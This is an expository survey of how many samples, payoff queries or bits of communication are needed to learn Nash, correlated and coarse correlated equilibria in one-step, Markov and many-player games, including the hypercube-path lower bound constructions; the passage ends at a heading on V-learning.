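# How Many Samples It Takes to Learn Equilibria in Large and Many-Player Games

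## Games, equilibria and what counts as a sample

Game theory is the study of situations in which each player's result depends on the actions of all the players. An equilibrium is a way of playing that no player has reason to abandon while the others keep to it. When the rules and payoffs are fully known, finding an equilibrium is a problem of computation. Often they aren't, and the players have to learn what their actions lead to by trying them. In the theory of learning in games, the usual measure of how much trying this takes is sample complexity, the number of observations a learner needs before it can play, with a stated probability, to within a stated accuracy of an equilibrium. That number may be a few hundred, or more than any computer could collect, depending on the game, the type of equilibrium sought, and what a single observation contains.

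### Games with one step, many steps and hidden information

In a one-step game, all players choose at the same time, receive their payoffs and stop. A standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either dares (keeps going) or swerves. The first number in each cell is driver 1's payoff.

| | Driver 2 dares | Driver 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 dares | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
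| Driver 1 swerves | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

One choice of action by every player at once is a joint action. Chicken has four.

A Markov game extends play over H steps. At each step, the current state and the joint action determine the rewards and the chances of each next state. Suppose the drivers meet three times on a road that is either open or blocked. On the open road they play Chicken, but if both dare, there is an even chance that the wreck blocks the road for the rest of the game. Nobody earns anything on a blocked road, so daring also puts later rewards at risk. In standard notation, a game has m players, S states and A_i actions for player i. Here m = 2, S = 2, H = 3 and each driver has two actions, so a learner may have to discover the consequences of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 combinations of state, step and joint action. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues,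 2026) scales every reward to lie between 0 and 1, as most of the field does. A whole game is then worth at most H, and an error of 1 equals the most a player can earn in one step.

Theorists model card games, where players don't see the full state as they do in a Markov game, in extensive form, which is a tree of moves in which a player may not know everything that has happened. In a very small poker game, for example, two players each put one coin in the pot. Player 1 looks at a card, which is high or low with equal chance, and either folds or bets a second coin. Player 2 sees the bet but not the card, and either folds or matches the bet. If player 2 matches, player 1 wins the pot with a high card and loses it with a low one. Player 2 can face a bet in two positions, one where player 1 has a high card and one where the card is low, and has to act the same way in both. A group of positions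 that a player can't tell apart is called an information set. Player 1 has two information sets and player 2 has one. In equilibrium, player 1 always bets with a high card and bluffs with a low card one time in three, while player 2 matches a bet two times in three.

The literature is slightly confusing about how extensive-form games relate to Markov games. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes extensive-form games as Markov games in which each state has only one possible predecessor. This captures the tree structure but not hidden information, such as a card only one player can see. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2022) treats the two as different frameworks whose learning results do not transfer. Bounds for games with hidden information typically depend on the number of information sets, X for one player and Y for the other, while bounds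 for Markov games depend on the number of states.

### Policies, best responses and equilibria

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and step, while a general policy may depend on the whole history. Players who randomise independently follow a product policy. Players can also correlate their choices through a shared random signal, as drivers do at a traffic light.

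If the policies of everyone except player i are fixed, the other players become part of the environment, and player i faces an ordinary one-player decision problem. A policy that solves this problem is a best response. At least one best response is always deterministic, so player i never needs to randomise.

In a Nash equilibrium, the players act independently and each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and earns about 4.67 on average.

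A correlated equilibrium (CE) allows players' actions to depend on a signal. Suppose a referee draws one of three cards with equal probability (both swerve, only driver 1 dares, or only driver 2 dares) and privately tells each driver what to do. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to dare or swerve, so swerving earns 4 on average and daring earns 3.5. A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve, so daring earns 7, the highest payoff in the game. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each earns 5 on average, more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

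A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) weakens this further. A player who wants to deviate must commit to another policy before seeing any recommendation. In a one-step game with two actions per player, CCE and CE are the same, so an example of the difference needs a third action. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the referee picks one of the three actions at random and recommends it to both players, so that every round is a tie. A player who commits in advance to paper meets each of the opponent's actions equally often and still averages zero, so the arrangement is a CCE. But it is not a CE, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent heard it too, and wins by switching to paper.

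Every Nash equilibrium is a CE and every CE is a CCE, so a guarantee of learning a CCE is weaker than a guarantee of learning a Nash equilibrium. This difference matters when comparing their sample counts. It matters little in one-step two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the players reach a Nash equilibrium if each independently plays their own marginal distribution from a CCE. In the rock-paper-scissors example, that equilibrium is uniform random play.

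Learners only ever come close to an equilibrium, so the theory needs a distance. Song and colleagues define the Nash gap of a set of policies π as

gap(π) = max over players i of [ value to i of a best response to the others − value to i of π ].

Play with a gap of at most ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium, and the same inequality applied to correlated play defines an ε-CCE. If both drivers in Chicken always swerve, either could earn 7 instead of 6, so the gap is 1. For two-player zero-sum games, many papers add the two players' possible gains instead of taking the larger, and call the sum exploitability. In the poker game, suppose player 1 plays the equilibrium policy and player 2 folds to every bet. Player 1 earns a third of a coin per hand and could earn a full coin by always betting, while player 2 can't gain by changing policy, so the exploitability is two thirds of a coin. Song and colleagues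 measure the gap from one fixed starting state, while Chen and colleagues measure it from the worst starting state, which is a stricter test.

### What a learner may observe

The strongest form of access is the payoff query, in which the learner names a joint action in a one-step game and receives every player's exact payoff. Chicken has four joint actions, so four queries reveal all of its payoffs.

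A simulator, which papers call a generative model, lets the learner choose any state, step and joint action, and returns one randomly drawn next state. To estimate how often a wreck blocks the road after both players dare, the learner can query "open road, both dare" as many times as it likes. Chen and colleagues also assume that the learner already knows the rewards, so it only has to learn the transitions. They regard this assumption as convenient but not necessary.

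Most real learners have to get their data by playing the game. An episode is one run of the game from the start, and it reveals only what happened during that run. To learn about the blocked road at step 3, a learner must first cause a wreck, and half of its attempts at a given step will fail. It has to decide how much of its play to devote to exploring. This setting is still easier than the one an agent faces among strangers, because the procedures that Song and colleagues and Jin and colleagues study control all the players during training.

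The last source of samples is a fixed dataset of earlier play, perhaps by unknown policies, and the learner cannot try anything new. If the recorded drivers never both dared, the learner cannot estimate the chance of a blocked road from the data. Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the situations that a given policy, or a deviation from it, would reach.

These forms of access use different units, which makes their bounds easy to misread. A simulator sample is one transition, and an episode contains H transitions. Chen and colleagues prove that learning an ε-Nash equilibrium or an ε-CCE takes at least on the order of H⁴ S max A_i / ε² simulator samples, where max A_i is the largest number of actions available to any player. Jin and colleagues cite a lower bound of H³ S max A_i / ε² episodes. The two bounds represent the same amount of data, although the second formula is smaller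 by a factor of H. With H = 10, S = 100, ten actions per player and ε = 1, the formulas give ten million transitions and one million episodes of ten transitions each, ignoring constants.

A simulator can imitate an episode with H calls in a row, so a lower bound on simulator samples, divided by H, is also a lower bound on episodes for the same target. The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because an algorithm that succeeds with a simulator may fail when it has to reach each state by playing.

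### What a lower bound asserts

A lower bound is a theorem about all algorithms and a class of games. Chen and colleagues prove a typical one. For any number of players, two or more, they construct a collection of zero-sum Markov games. For every learner that uses fewer than c H⁴ S max A_i / ε² samples, where c is some small constant, the collection contains at least one game on which the learner ends with a gap above ε with probability at least 1/4.

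The theorem shows that every algorithm fails on some game, though different algorithms may fail on different games. No single game can make every algorithm fail, because for any particular game there is an algorithm that ignores all data and prints that game's equilibrium. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on the one-player version of the problem, makes the same point with an algorithm that always picks the first option, which is foolish in general but perfect whenever the first option happens to be best. A bound that holds on each instance separately has to exclude such algorithms by assumption, for example by considering only those that do reasonably well on every instance.

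A worst-case lower bound means that no method can guarantee success on every game in the class with fewer samples, even with faster hardware. Most games in the class, or all the games anyone cares about, may still need fewer samples.

### Coins and slot machines

The smallest case shows how such proofs work. Someone flips a coin T times. The coin is either fair or lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2, which is 0.55 when ε = 0.1. A decision rule must correctly identify the coin with probability at least 0.99, whichever coin it is.

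The rule must answer "biased" with probability at least 0.99 when the coin is biased and at most 0.01 when it is fair, so the two probabilities differ by at least 0.98. The textbook bounds how large this difference can be using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two coins, which is the average evidence that an observation gives for the true distribution over the rival one. The divergence is at most 2ε² for one flip, and it adds over independent flips, so it is at most 2Tε² for T flips. Pinsker's inequality states that, for any event, twice the squared difference between its two probabilities is at most the divergence. The difference is therefore at most ε√T.

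For the rule to work, ε√T must reach 0.98, so T must be at least about 0.96/ε². With ε = 0.1, that means 97 flips. The textbook gives a looser lower bound of 1/(4ε²), or 25 flips. The argument doesn't depend on how the rule works, so it covers every possible rule. The lower bound is well below the number of flips needed in practice. By the usual normal approximation, a rule that compares the number of heads with a threshold needs roughly 2,200 flips to be 99% reliable. The bound still scales correctly, since halving the bias quadruples the number of flips needed.

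Stopping a test as soon as the evidence suffices can reduce the number of samples needed, but it doesn't change how that number scales with the gap between the options. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, compare tests on two normally distributed options when the tester knows the two means but not which option has the higher one. For small error probabilities, a test that may stop early needs on average a quarter of the draws of the best fixed-size test, and both numbers grow with the inverse square of the gap between the means. When the means are unknown, this advantage disappears in the normal case.

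The coin example extends to K slot machines, or "arms". One arm pays out with probability (1 + ε)/2 and the rest with probability 1/2. The learner chooses which arm to pull each time and must eventually name the best one. This is a one-step, single-player game with noisy payoffs.

The proof of a lower bound on the number of pulls starts with the case where all K arms are fair. The algorithm has T pulls in total, so at least two thirds of the arms get no more than 3T/K pulls on average. By the same kind of counting, at least two thirds of the arms each have a probability of at most 3/K of being the final answer. At least a third of the arms therefore meet both conditions. If one of these arms is now made the good one, only pulls of that arm can reveal the change. By the coin argument, the algorithm's behaviour hardly changes until it has pulled the arm on the order of 1/ε² times. Until then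 it still pulls the arm rarely and usually gives the wrong answer. Since any of these arms could be the good one, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² pulls of nearly every arm, or K/ε² in all. For ten arms and ε = 0.1, K/ε² is 1,000.

As with the coin, the proved constants are much smaller than the formula suggests. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016) gives an explicit bound for the case where the good arm has mean 1/2 + ε. Any algorithm that makes fewer than K/(70ε²) pulls misses the best arm with probability at least 1/3 on some instance. This bound is only about 14 pulls for ten arms and ε = 0.1, but about 1.4 million for ten thousand arms and ε = 0.01. Lower bounds of this kind are therefore more useful for showing how the required number of pulls grows than for estimating it in small cases.

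In the bandit problem, the worst case can also require many more pulls than an ordinary one. Kaufmann and colleagues review algorithms whose number of pulls adapts to the instance and grows with the sum, over all arms, of one over the squared gap to the best arm (for the best arm itself, the gap to the runner-up). If nine arms trail the best by 0.1, the sum is 1,000, but if they trail by 0.5, it is 40. Hard instances are not rare, however, within the family that the proof constructs. The textbook shows that if the good arm is chosen at random, every algorithm with too few pulls errs with probability at least 1/12.

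### Counting joint actions

A game in which only one player's choices affect the outcome is a bandit problem, so the K in the bandit bound reappears in games as the number of actions of a single player. A full description of a one-step game with m players lists payoffs for every joint action, and there are A_1 × A_2 × … × A_m of those. Jin and colleagues call the growth of this number with the number of players the curse of multiagents. In their example, ten players with ten actions each have 100 individual actions in total but 10^10 joint actions, and a Markov game has that many in every state at every step. A learner that made a million payoff queries a second would get through one such table in under three hours. With twenty players, the table would have 10^20 entries and the same learner would need about three million years.

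A learner may find an equilibrium without reading most of the table, so the table's size is not itself a lower bound on the number of samples. The lower bound that Chen and colleagues prove grows only with the size of the largest single action set. However, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) and Song and colleagues both cite earlier work on payoff queries showing that, for Nash equilibria, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of players in the worst case.

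## Payoff queries needed to find a Nash equilibrium among many players

The earlier work on payoff queries concerns one-step games in which each of m players chooses between two actions. The answers contain no noise, and the learner may choose queries at random, adapt them to earlier answers, and use unlimited computation between them. Even so, there is a constant ε > 0 for which finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes 2^(Ω(m)) queries in the worst case, meaning at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0 and all large m. Reading the whole payoff table takes 2^m queries, so a better algorithm could only reduce the constant in the exponent.

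### Steps towards the bound

Hart and Nisan showed in 2013 that deterministic algorithms need exponentially many queries to find even an approximate correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so finding an approximate Nash equilibrium also takes these algorithms exponentially many queries. Hart and Nisan left open whether randomised algorithms could find one with fewer queries. Babichenko showed in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018), first presented in 2014, that randomised algorithms also need exponentially many, at least for a stricter kind of approximation.

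A well-supported equilibrium is stricter than an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium, which only requires each player's average payoff to be within ε of the best possible. If ε = 0.01, a player in an ordinary equilibrium can put 1% probability on an action whose payoff is 0.5 below the best, because this loses only 0.005 on average. A well-supported equilibrium rules this out, since every action a player uses must have a payoff within ε of the best. Ordinary equilibria might therefore be easier to find. A learner can convert an ordinary equilibrium into a well-supported one by moving each player's probability from bad actions to good ones, but each shift changes the other players' payoffs, and m small shifts can add up to a large change. To keep that change small, Babichenko's conversion has to start from an ordinary equilibrium with error ε²/(16m), so the resulting bound for ordinary equilibria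 covers only errors that shrink like 1/m.

Chen, Cheng and Tang then proved a lower bound of 2^(Ω(m/log m)) for ordinary equilibria with constant ε. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, improved this to 2^(Ω(m)). Rubinstein also proved that the bound still holds even if a small constant fraction of the players are arbitrarily far from a best response, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to satisfy every player.

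### A path hidden in a hypercube

The proofs for randomised algorithms take a search problem that is clearly hard and encode it as a game. Babichenko's proof is the easiest to follow.

Each string of d bits labels a corner of a d-dimensional cube, and two corners are neighbours if their strings differ in one bit. A path starts at a known corner and moves from neighbour to neighbour, and the searcher has to find the corner where it ends. Each query names a corner and returns whether the path goes through it and, if so, which corners come just before and after it on the path.

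Babichenko generates the path by taking a random walk of 2^(d/3) steps on the cube and cutting out any loops. An algorithm can find the end by following the path from the start, which takes exponentially many queries, or by guessing a corner further along and continuing from there. Guessing is very unlikely to work because after d² more steps the walk is almost equally likely to be at any corner, so a guess matches any particular later point with probability at most 2 × 2^(−d). There are at most 2^(d/3) later points, so even with 2^(d/3) guesses, the chance of hitting one is at most 2 × 2^(−d/3).

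The formal proof lets the searcher see the next d² corners of the path after every query, without counting these as queries. Even so, a searcher who makes 2^(d/3)/d⁴ queries finds the end with probability at most 3 × 2^(−d/3). For d = 300, a searcher could make more than 10^20 queries and still have almost no chance of success.

### From the path to a game

The next step turns the path into a continuous function. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous function from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. In 1989, Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis showed how to build such a function f from a path so that the only points f leaves nearly unmoved are close to the path's end.

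The function pushes every point a short distance. It pushes points on the path forwards along it, and points far from the path in a fixed default direction. The difficulty is changing between these directions without the push vanishing in between. Rubinstein's version does this in layers. A little way off the path the push points towards the path, further out it points backwards, and beyond that it takes the default direction. Each layer's direction is at right angles to the next, so blending two neighbouring layers never gives zero. The pushes can cancel only where the path stops.

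In the version that Babichenko uses, f moves every point outside a small region around the end of the path by at least 1/88 in some coordinate. The function is also 79-Lipschitz, meaning it stretches the distance between two points by a factor of at most 79. Computing f at a point takes only one query to the path, to find out what the path does at the corresponding corner.

The last step is a game whose equilibria are fixed points of f. It has two groups of d players, and each player picks a number from the grid 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1. Together, the first group's numbers a_1, …, a_d form a point a in the cube, and the second group's form a point b. The payoffs, up to rescaling, are

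first group, player i: −(a_i − b_i)²
second group, player i: −(b_i − f_i(a))²

where f_i(a) is the i-th coordinate of f(a). The first group tries to match the second group's point, and the second group tries to match the point to which f sends the first group's.

Players may randomise, but this changes little. If b_i is random, the expected penalty for a first-group player is the squared distance from a_i to the average of b_i, plus the variance of b_i. The player can't affect the variance, so it aims for the average. Beyond the variance, the penalty is at most 1/(4k²) at the nearest grid point and at least 1/k² at any grid point other than the two on either side of the average. In a well-supported equilibrium with an error below 3/(4k²), each player therefore uses only those two grid points. The same reasoning applies to the second group. So a is close to b and b is close to f(a), which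 means f(a) is close to a. Such a point exists only near the end of the path, so a learner who finds an equilibrium has found the end.

Payoff queries can't speed up this search. All the payoffs at a joint action (a, b) follow from a, b and f(a), and a single query to the path gives f(a). A learner that makes T payoff queries therefore learns no more than a searcher who asks about T corners. Since nearly all corners lie off the path, nearly all joint actions have the same payoffs whichever path is used to build the game, and the learner can predict those payoffs without a query. The location of the equilibrium depends on every step of the path.

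In this first game, rounding errors add up to (79 + 3)/(2k), which must be at most 1/88, so k = 3,608 and each player has 3,609 actions. To reduce this to two actions per player, Babichenko replaces each player with a row of 3,695 players, one at each interior point of a slightly finer grid. Each chooses only whether to point up or down the grid, and the place where two neighbours point at each other serves as the row's number.

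Rubinstein improves the result by changing the function. In the 1989 construction, neighbouring corners differ in one coordinate, so the push along the path may show up in a single coordinate and leave only one player with much to gain. Rubinstein first renames the corners with an error-correcting code, a set of longer strings of which any two differ in a constant fraction of positions. Each step of the path then changes a constant fraction of the coordinates. As a result, away from the end of the path, a constant fraction of the players can gain by deviating, which is too many for the learner to treat as exceptions.

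### How strong the bound is in numbers

As proved, the bound is nontrivial only for very large games and very small errors. For m players with 3,609 actions each, Babichenko's bound is 16 × 2^(m/6)/m⁴ queries, which exceeds one query only above about 150 players. For two-action players, the exponent is m/22,170, and the bound is trivial below about 550,000 players. The error ε is about one in 14 million. Babichenko calls these constants poor and lists improving them as an open problem.

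At the other extreme, finding a ½-Nash equilibrium of a two-action game takes no queries. If every player picks each action with equal probability, nobody can gain more than 1/2 by deviating. The theorem rules out any general method whose number of queries grows polynomially with the number of players at every fixed accuracy, but it doesn't establish that a game with 20 players and ε = 0.1 is hard.

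On some games, a learner that makes fewer payoff queries than the bound has only an exponentially small chance of success. A single probability distribution over games is also hard for every such learner.

Suppose the learner can make more powerful queries, naming any probability distribution over joint actions and receiving every player's average payoff to within δ. Babichenko's bound becomes δ² × 2^(Ω(m)), which is still exponential unless δ is exponentially small. Such a bound requires a limit on precision. If all payoffs are 0 or 1 and the averages are exact, a learner could give each joint action a weight proportional to a different power of two and read a player's entire payoff table from the binary digits of one average.

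### Players who know their own payoffs

The query model arguably assumes too little initial knowledge. Firms in a market usually know their own profits and are uncertain only about other firms' profits. Query bounds don't cover this case, because a player who knows its own payoffs can compute a best response without any queries.

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, therefore split the m players into two groups and count the bits the groups exchange instead. Each group knows all its own members' payoffs and has unlimited computing power. For some constant ε, the groups still need to exchange 2^(Ω(m)) bits to find an ε-Nash equilibrium, even if a fraction ε of the players may act arbitrarily. Earlier bounds of this kind covered only exact equilibria or equilibria in which no player randomises.

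The proof splits the information about the path between the two camps so that neither can read it alone. For each bit of information about a corner, one camp holds a long list of bits and the other holds the position of the correct bit in that list. A short exchange therefore reveals what the path does at any one corner. A simulation theorem, a general tool for turning query bounds into communication bounds, then shows that no protocol can find the end of the path with subexponential communication.

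In the imitation game, the second group's payoffs depend on f, which neither camp knows. Babichenko and Rubinstein solve this problem by adding players who are rewarded for correctly announcing the current corner, the positions in the lists and the bits at those positions. In equilibrium these players announce the truth, so the second group can use their announcements to compute f. Each player's payoff then depends only on data that its own camp holds.

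Checking a proposed equilibrium, by contrast, takes little communication, because each camp can work out whether any of its members would gain by deviating and report the answer in one bit. Approximate equilibria with short descriptions also always exist, so the exponential communication is needed only to find one.

For two players with N actions each, a table has N² entries, and sending all of it is always enough. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that the players need at least a small power of N. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised this to N^(2−o(1)) bits, where o(1) stands for a term that goes to zero as N grows. For a small enough constant ε, no protocol does substantially better than sending nearly the whole table. Göös and Rubinstein compare this with the known bounds for weaker equilibria:

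| Target, two players with N actions each | Payoff queries | Bits of communication |
|---|---|---|
| ε-Nash equilibrium | at least N^(2−o(1)) | at least N^(2−o(1)) |
| ε-correlated equilibrium | at least order N | at most order N log N |
| ε-coarse correlated equilibrium | order N, up to logarithms | at most a power of log N |

In a zero-sum game, an approximate CCE yields an approximate Nash equilibrium, so the last row covers both. The hard two-player games are therefore those where the players' interests are neither fully opposed nor fully shared.

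### How fast learning dynamics can reach Nash

Communication bounds directly imply bounds on learning by repeated play. A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's next move depends only on its own payoffs and everyone's earlier moves. Most rules that economists propose as models of human learning are uncoupled, as are learning algorithms that treat other agents as part of the environment.

In a two-action game, m players reveal m bits per round through their actions. If reaching an equilibrium takes 2^(Ω(m)) bits, it takes at least 2^(Ω(m))/m rounds, which is still exponential. Conitzer and Sandholm observed that an upper bound on bits also gives an upper bound on rounds, because players can encode messages in their actions. The number of bits and the number of rounds needed are therefore the same up to a logarithmic factor.

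Some uncoupled rules do reach approximate Nash equilibria. According to Babichenko and Rubinstein, all the known ones amount to exhaustive search, in which players who notice they are doing badly switch to random actions until everyone happens to be satisfied. They prove that every uncoupled rule needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case. Göös and Rubinstein hold that a plausible account of how players arrive at an equilibrium must at least be uncoupled and faster than exhaustive search. On that view, the communication bounds are strong evidence that no plausible account works for all games. The bounds don't show that learning is slow in any particular market or game, and simple rules settle quickly in many games.

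Babichenko's query bound gives a similar result for other rules, which needn't be uncoupled. For regret matching, best-reply dynamics, replicator dynamics and many others, an outside observer can compute everyone's next move with at most 2m new payoff queries per round when players have two actions. If such a rule reached a well-supported equilibrium in a subexponential number of rounds, the observer could simulate it and find the equilibrium with fewer queries than the bound requires.

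### Why correlated equilibria are cheaper

Randomised algorithms can use no-regret learning to find approximate correlated equilibria with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with m. In every round, each player tracks how much more it would have earned so far with each of its actions, and shifts probability towards those that would have earned more. The algorithm draws a joint action from the current probabilities and queries it, along with the m joint actions in which a single player switches.

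The learner can stop once every player's average regret is at most ε. Drawing a past round at random and recommending to each player the action they took in it then gives an ε-CCE, which in a two-action game is also a correlated equilibrium with error at most 2ε. The number of rounds grows like (log m)/ε². With 100 players and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is about 460 rounds of 101 queries each, or 46,500 queries in a game with 10^30 joint actions. Jin and colleagues' V-learning extends the same idea to Markov games.

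This works because the learner's answer is the record of play. Each player's regret depends only on the joint actions in the record and on single switches away from them, and the learner has queried all of these. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently, which they usually don't do in the record. In Chicken, for example, a record that alternates between "only driver 1 dares" and "only driver 2 dares" is a correlated equilibrium. If each driver instead dares independently half the time, both dare in a quarter of all rounds, and each earns 3.75 on average but could earn 4 by always swerving. With many players, making their choices independent in this way spreads probability over a vast number of joint actions that the learner has never queried.

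The method needs both randomness and a tolerance for error. Without randomness, Hart and Nisan's exponential bound applies. Goldberg and Katzman (2021) give a simpler argument in *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games*, and it is easiest to see for Nash equilibria. Let 100 players form 50 pairs, and let each pair play matching pennies, where one player earns 1 if their actions match and the other earns 1 if they differ. In a 0.1-Nash equilibrium, no pair can play any one combination more than 55% of the time. The pairs randomise independently, so no joint action of all 100 players has a probability above 0.55^50, or about one in ten trillion.

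Suppose a deterministic algorithm makes some queries and outputs such an equilibrium. An adversary can change the payoffs at every joint action the algorithm didn't query, so that player 1 earns 1 there for the action it uses less often in the output and 0 for the other. The algorithm receives the same answers as before and gives the same output, but player 1 could now gain almost 1/2 by switching. To avoid this, the algorithm would have to make more than a trillion queries. This argument doesn't apply to a randomised algorithm, because the adversary can't know in advance which payoffs the algorithm will query.

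Goldberg and Katzman also state the argument for correlated equilibria, but it has a gap there because the pairs don't have to be independent. All 50 pairs could copy one random draw from the four combinations of actions. No player could then gain by deviating, and this would use only four joint actions, which an algorithm can easily query along with every switch by a single player. The exponential bound for correlated equilibria therefore depends on Hart and Nisan's proof, which starts from a different search problem.

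Finding an exact correlated equilibrium takes exponentially many payoff queries, even for randomized algorithms. This difficulty comes from relying on queries. Babichenko and Rubinstein point out that players who know their own payoffs can find an exact correlated equilibrium by exchanging only polynomially many bits.

### Whether ordinary games escape the bound

The hard games look contrived, since real-life payoffs don't encode a random walk through a hypercube. More precisely, a typical game of this kind has no short description, because its hidden path is exponentially long and random. Babichenko cites a result by Goldberg and Roth that if a game has a description of p bits in a known format, then a number of queries polynomial in m, p and the number of actions is enough to find an approximate well-supported equilibrium. This is plausible because p bits can distinguish at most 2^p games,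 so a learner that could rule out half of the remaining candidates each round would be done after p rounds.

Every game that runs on a computer has a short description, its program, so the exponential query bound doesn't apply to it. However, Goldberg and Roth's algorithm takes exponential computing time, and finding equilibria of games with short descriptions is computationally hard even when the description is known. So the objection shows that learners of ordinary games don't necessarily lack data, but it doesn't provide a practical way to learn those games.

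Another natural restriction limits how much players can affect each other. In a λ-Lipschitz game, one player's change of action alters any other player's payoff by at most λ. A large market with many small traders is roughly like this. Azrieli and Shmaya, who introduced these games, proved that if λ is small enough, there is an ε-Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. With m players and two actions each, λ ≤ ε/√(8m log(4m)) is small enough.

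Goldberg and Katzman show that finding such a pure equilibrium can still take λ² × 2^(Ω(mλ/ε)) queries, where mλ is roughly the combined influence of the other players on one player's payoff. At the largest λ the theorem allows, the exponent grows like √(m/log m), which is much slower than m but still unbounded.

Their proof replaces each player of an arbitrary game with a group of L copies, each of which plays against the average behaviour of the other groups. Each copy has 1/L of the original player's influence. A group in which 30% of the copies pick the first action corresponds to one player who picks it with probability 0.3, so a pure equilibrium among the groups gives a mixed equilibrium of the original game. A fast method for finding pure equilibria in games with weak influence would therefore also find mixed equilibria quickly in arbitrary games, which Babichenko's bound rules out.

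When influence is weaker still, at λ = 1/m, the exponent in Goldberg and Katzman's bound no longer grows with m. They cite an algorithm for two-action games of this kind that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in which players may randomise. It works for any error above 1/8, and the number of queries it needs grows only with the logarithm of m.

High accuracy still takes many queries. Multiplying all payoffs in a hard game by λ makes the game λ-Lipschitz and shrinks the error in proportion. Finding a well-supported equilibrium to within a small constant times λ therefore takes exponentially many queries for every λ. Weak influence between players reduces the number of queries only when the learner accepts errors that are large compared with the effect one player can have on another's payoff.

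Real groups often contain a few powerful players and many weak ones. To model this, Goldberg and Katzman give each player its own limit on its influence and show that the error they can guarantee depends on the sum of these limits, Λ. In two-action games with Λ of at least 1, polynomially many queries are enough to find a Nash equilibrium to within any error above Λ/8, or just above 1/4 when Λ = 2. Once Λ reaches 4, this guarantee is no better than uniform random play, which achieves an error of 1/2 without any queries.

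## Sampling bounds for Markov games and algorithms that avoid the joint action space

In a one-step game with exact payoffs, a learner never needs to query a joint action twice. A Markov game has a separate table of joint actions for every state and step, and each entry is a probability distribution over next states that the learner must estimate from many samples. The exponential bound on payoff queries for Nash equilibria among many players still applies, since a one-step game is a Markov game with H = 1. For CCE and CE, and for Nash equilibria of two-player zero-sum games, there are algorithms whose sample requirement doesn't grow with the number of joint actions.

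### Estimating every transition

The most direct approach is the plug-in method. The learner calls the simulator N times for every combination of state, step and joint action, and records how often each next state follows. It then treats these frequencies as the true probabilities and computes an equilibrium of the estimated game. For any ε up to √H, it is enough for N to be on the order of H³/ε², up to a logarithm, whether the target is a Nash equilibrium or a CCE. There are S × H × A_1 × … × A_m combinations, so the total is about

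H⁴ S (A_1 × A_2 × … × A_m) / ε² samples.

The factor H³ comes from how errors add up over the H steps of the game. At each step, N samples estimate the average future reward over the possible next states, with an error of about the standard deviation divided by √N. The variances at successive steps add up to the variance of the player's total reward, which is at most H². If they are spread evenly, each step has a variance of H and contributes an error of √(H/N), for a total of H√(H/N). Setting this equal to ε gives N = H³/ε². A cruder argument lets future rewards vary by up to H at every step, which gives a total error of H²/√N and requires N = H⁴/ε². With H = 10 and ε = 1, the cruder argument requires 10,000 calls per combination instead of 1,000.

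Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, made this argument for two-player zero-sum games with no fixed end, where each step's rewards count γ times as much as the previous step's. Here 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. The equilibrium of the estimated game depends on the same samples whose errors the proof has to bound. To handle this dependence, they use an auxiliary game in which play stays at a chosen state once it gets there, so the values in that game don't depend on the samples drawn at that state.

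Accurate values also don't guarantee good policies, because a small change in the estimated values can greatly change an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues obtain the best rate for policies only if the solver for the estimated game is smooth, meaning that small changes in the values lead to small changes in its output. For other solvers, their bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)².

### A lower bound built from players who do nothing

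Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, prove the lower bound of order H⁴ S max A_i / ε² simulator samples by a short reduction. Suppose player 1 has the most actions. They start with a family of single-player problems that are known to be hard to learn, with S states and A_1 actions, and add other players whose A_i actions have no effect. Player 1 receives the rewards of the original problem, player m receives their negatives, and everyone else receives zero.

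Only player 1's actions have any effect, so finding an equilibrium of the game means finding a good policy for player 1. Learning equilibria therefore requires at least as many samples as solving the single-player problems.

A rough calculation shows where the single-player bound comes from. Suppose player 1 earns 1 per step until it drops out of the game, and most actions have a 1/H chance of making it drop out. In each state and at each step, one action has a slightly smaller chance, 1/H − δ. Missing that action once reduces later rewards by about δH, and missing it at every step reduces them by about δH², so a policy with an error below ε = δH² has to find most of these actions. Telling a probability of 1/H from 1/H − δ takes about (1/H)/δ² = H³/ε² samples. With H = 10 and ε = 1, the learner has to distinguish a 10% chance from a 9% chance, which takes about 1,000 samples, ignoring constants.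 It has to do this for S × H × A_1 combinations of state, step and action, which gives H⁴ S A_1 / ε² samples in total.

This bound has no term that grows exponentially with the number of players, and it is not specific to Nash equilibria. Only one player is active in the games used to prove it, so Nash equilibria, CE and CCE are equally hard to learn in them. Many-player Nash equilibria are hard to learn because the players' best actions depend on each other, and these games have no such dependence. Neither this bound nor the exponential query bound rules out learning a CCE with close to H⁴ S max A_i / ε² samples.

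### V-learning

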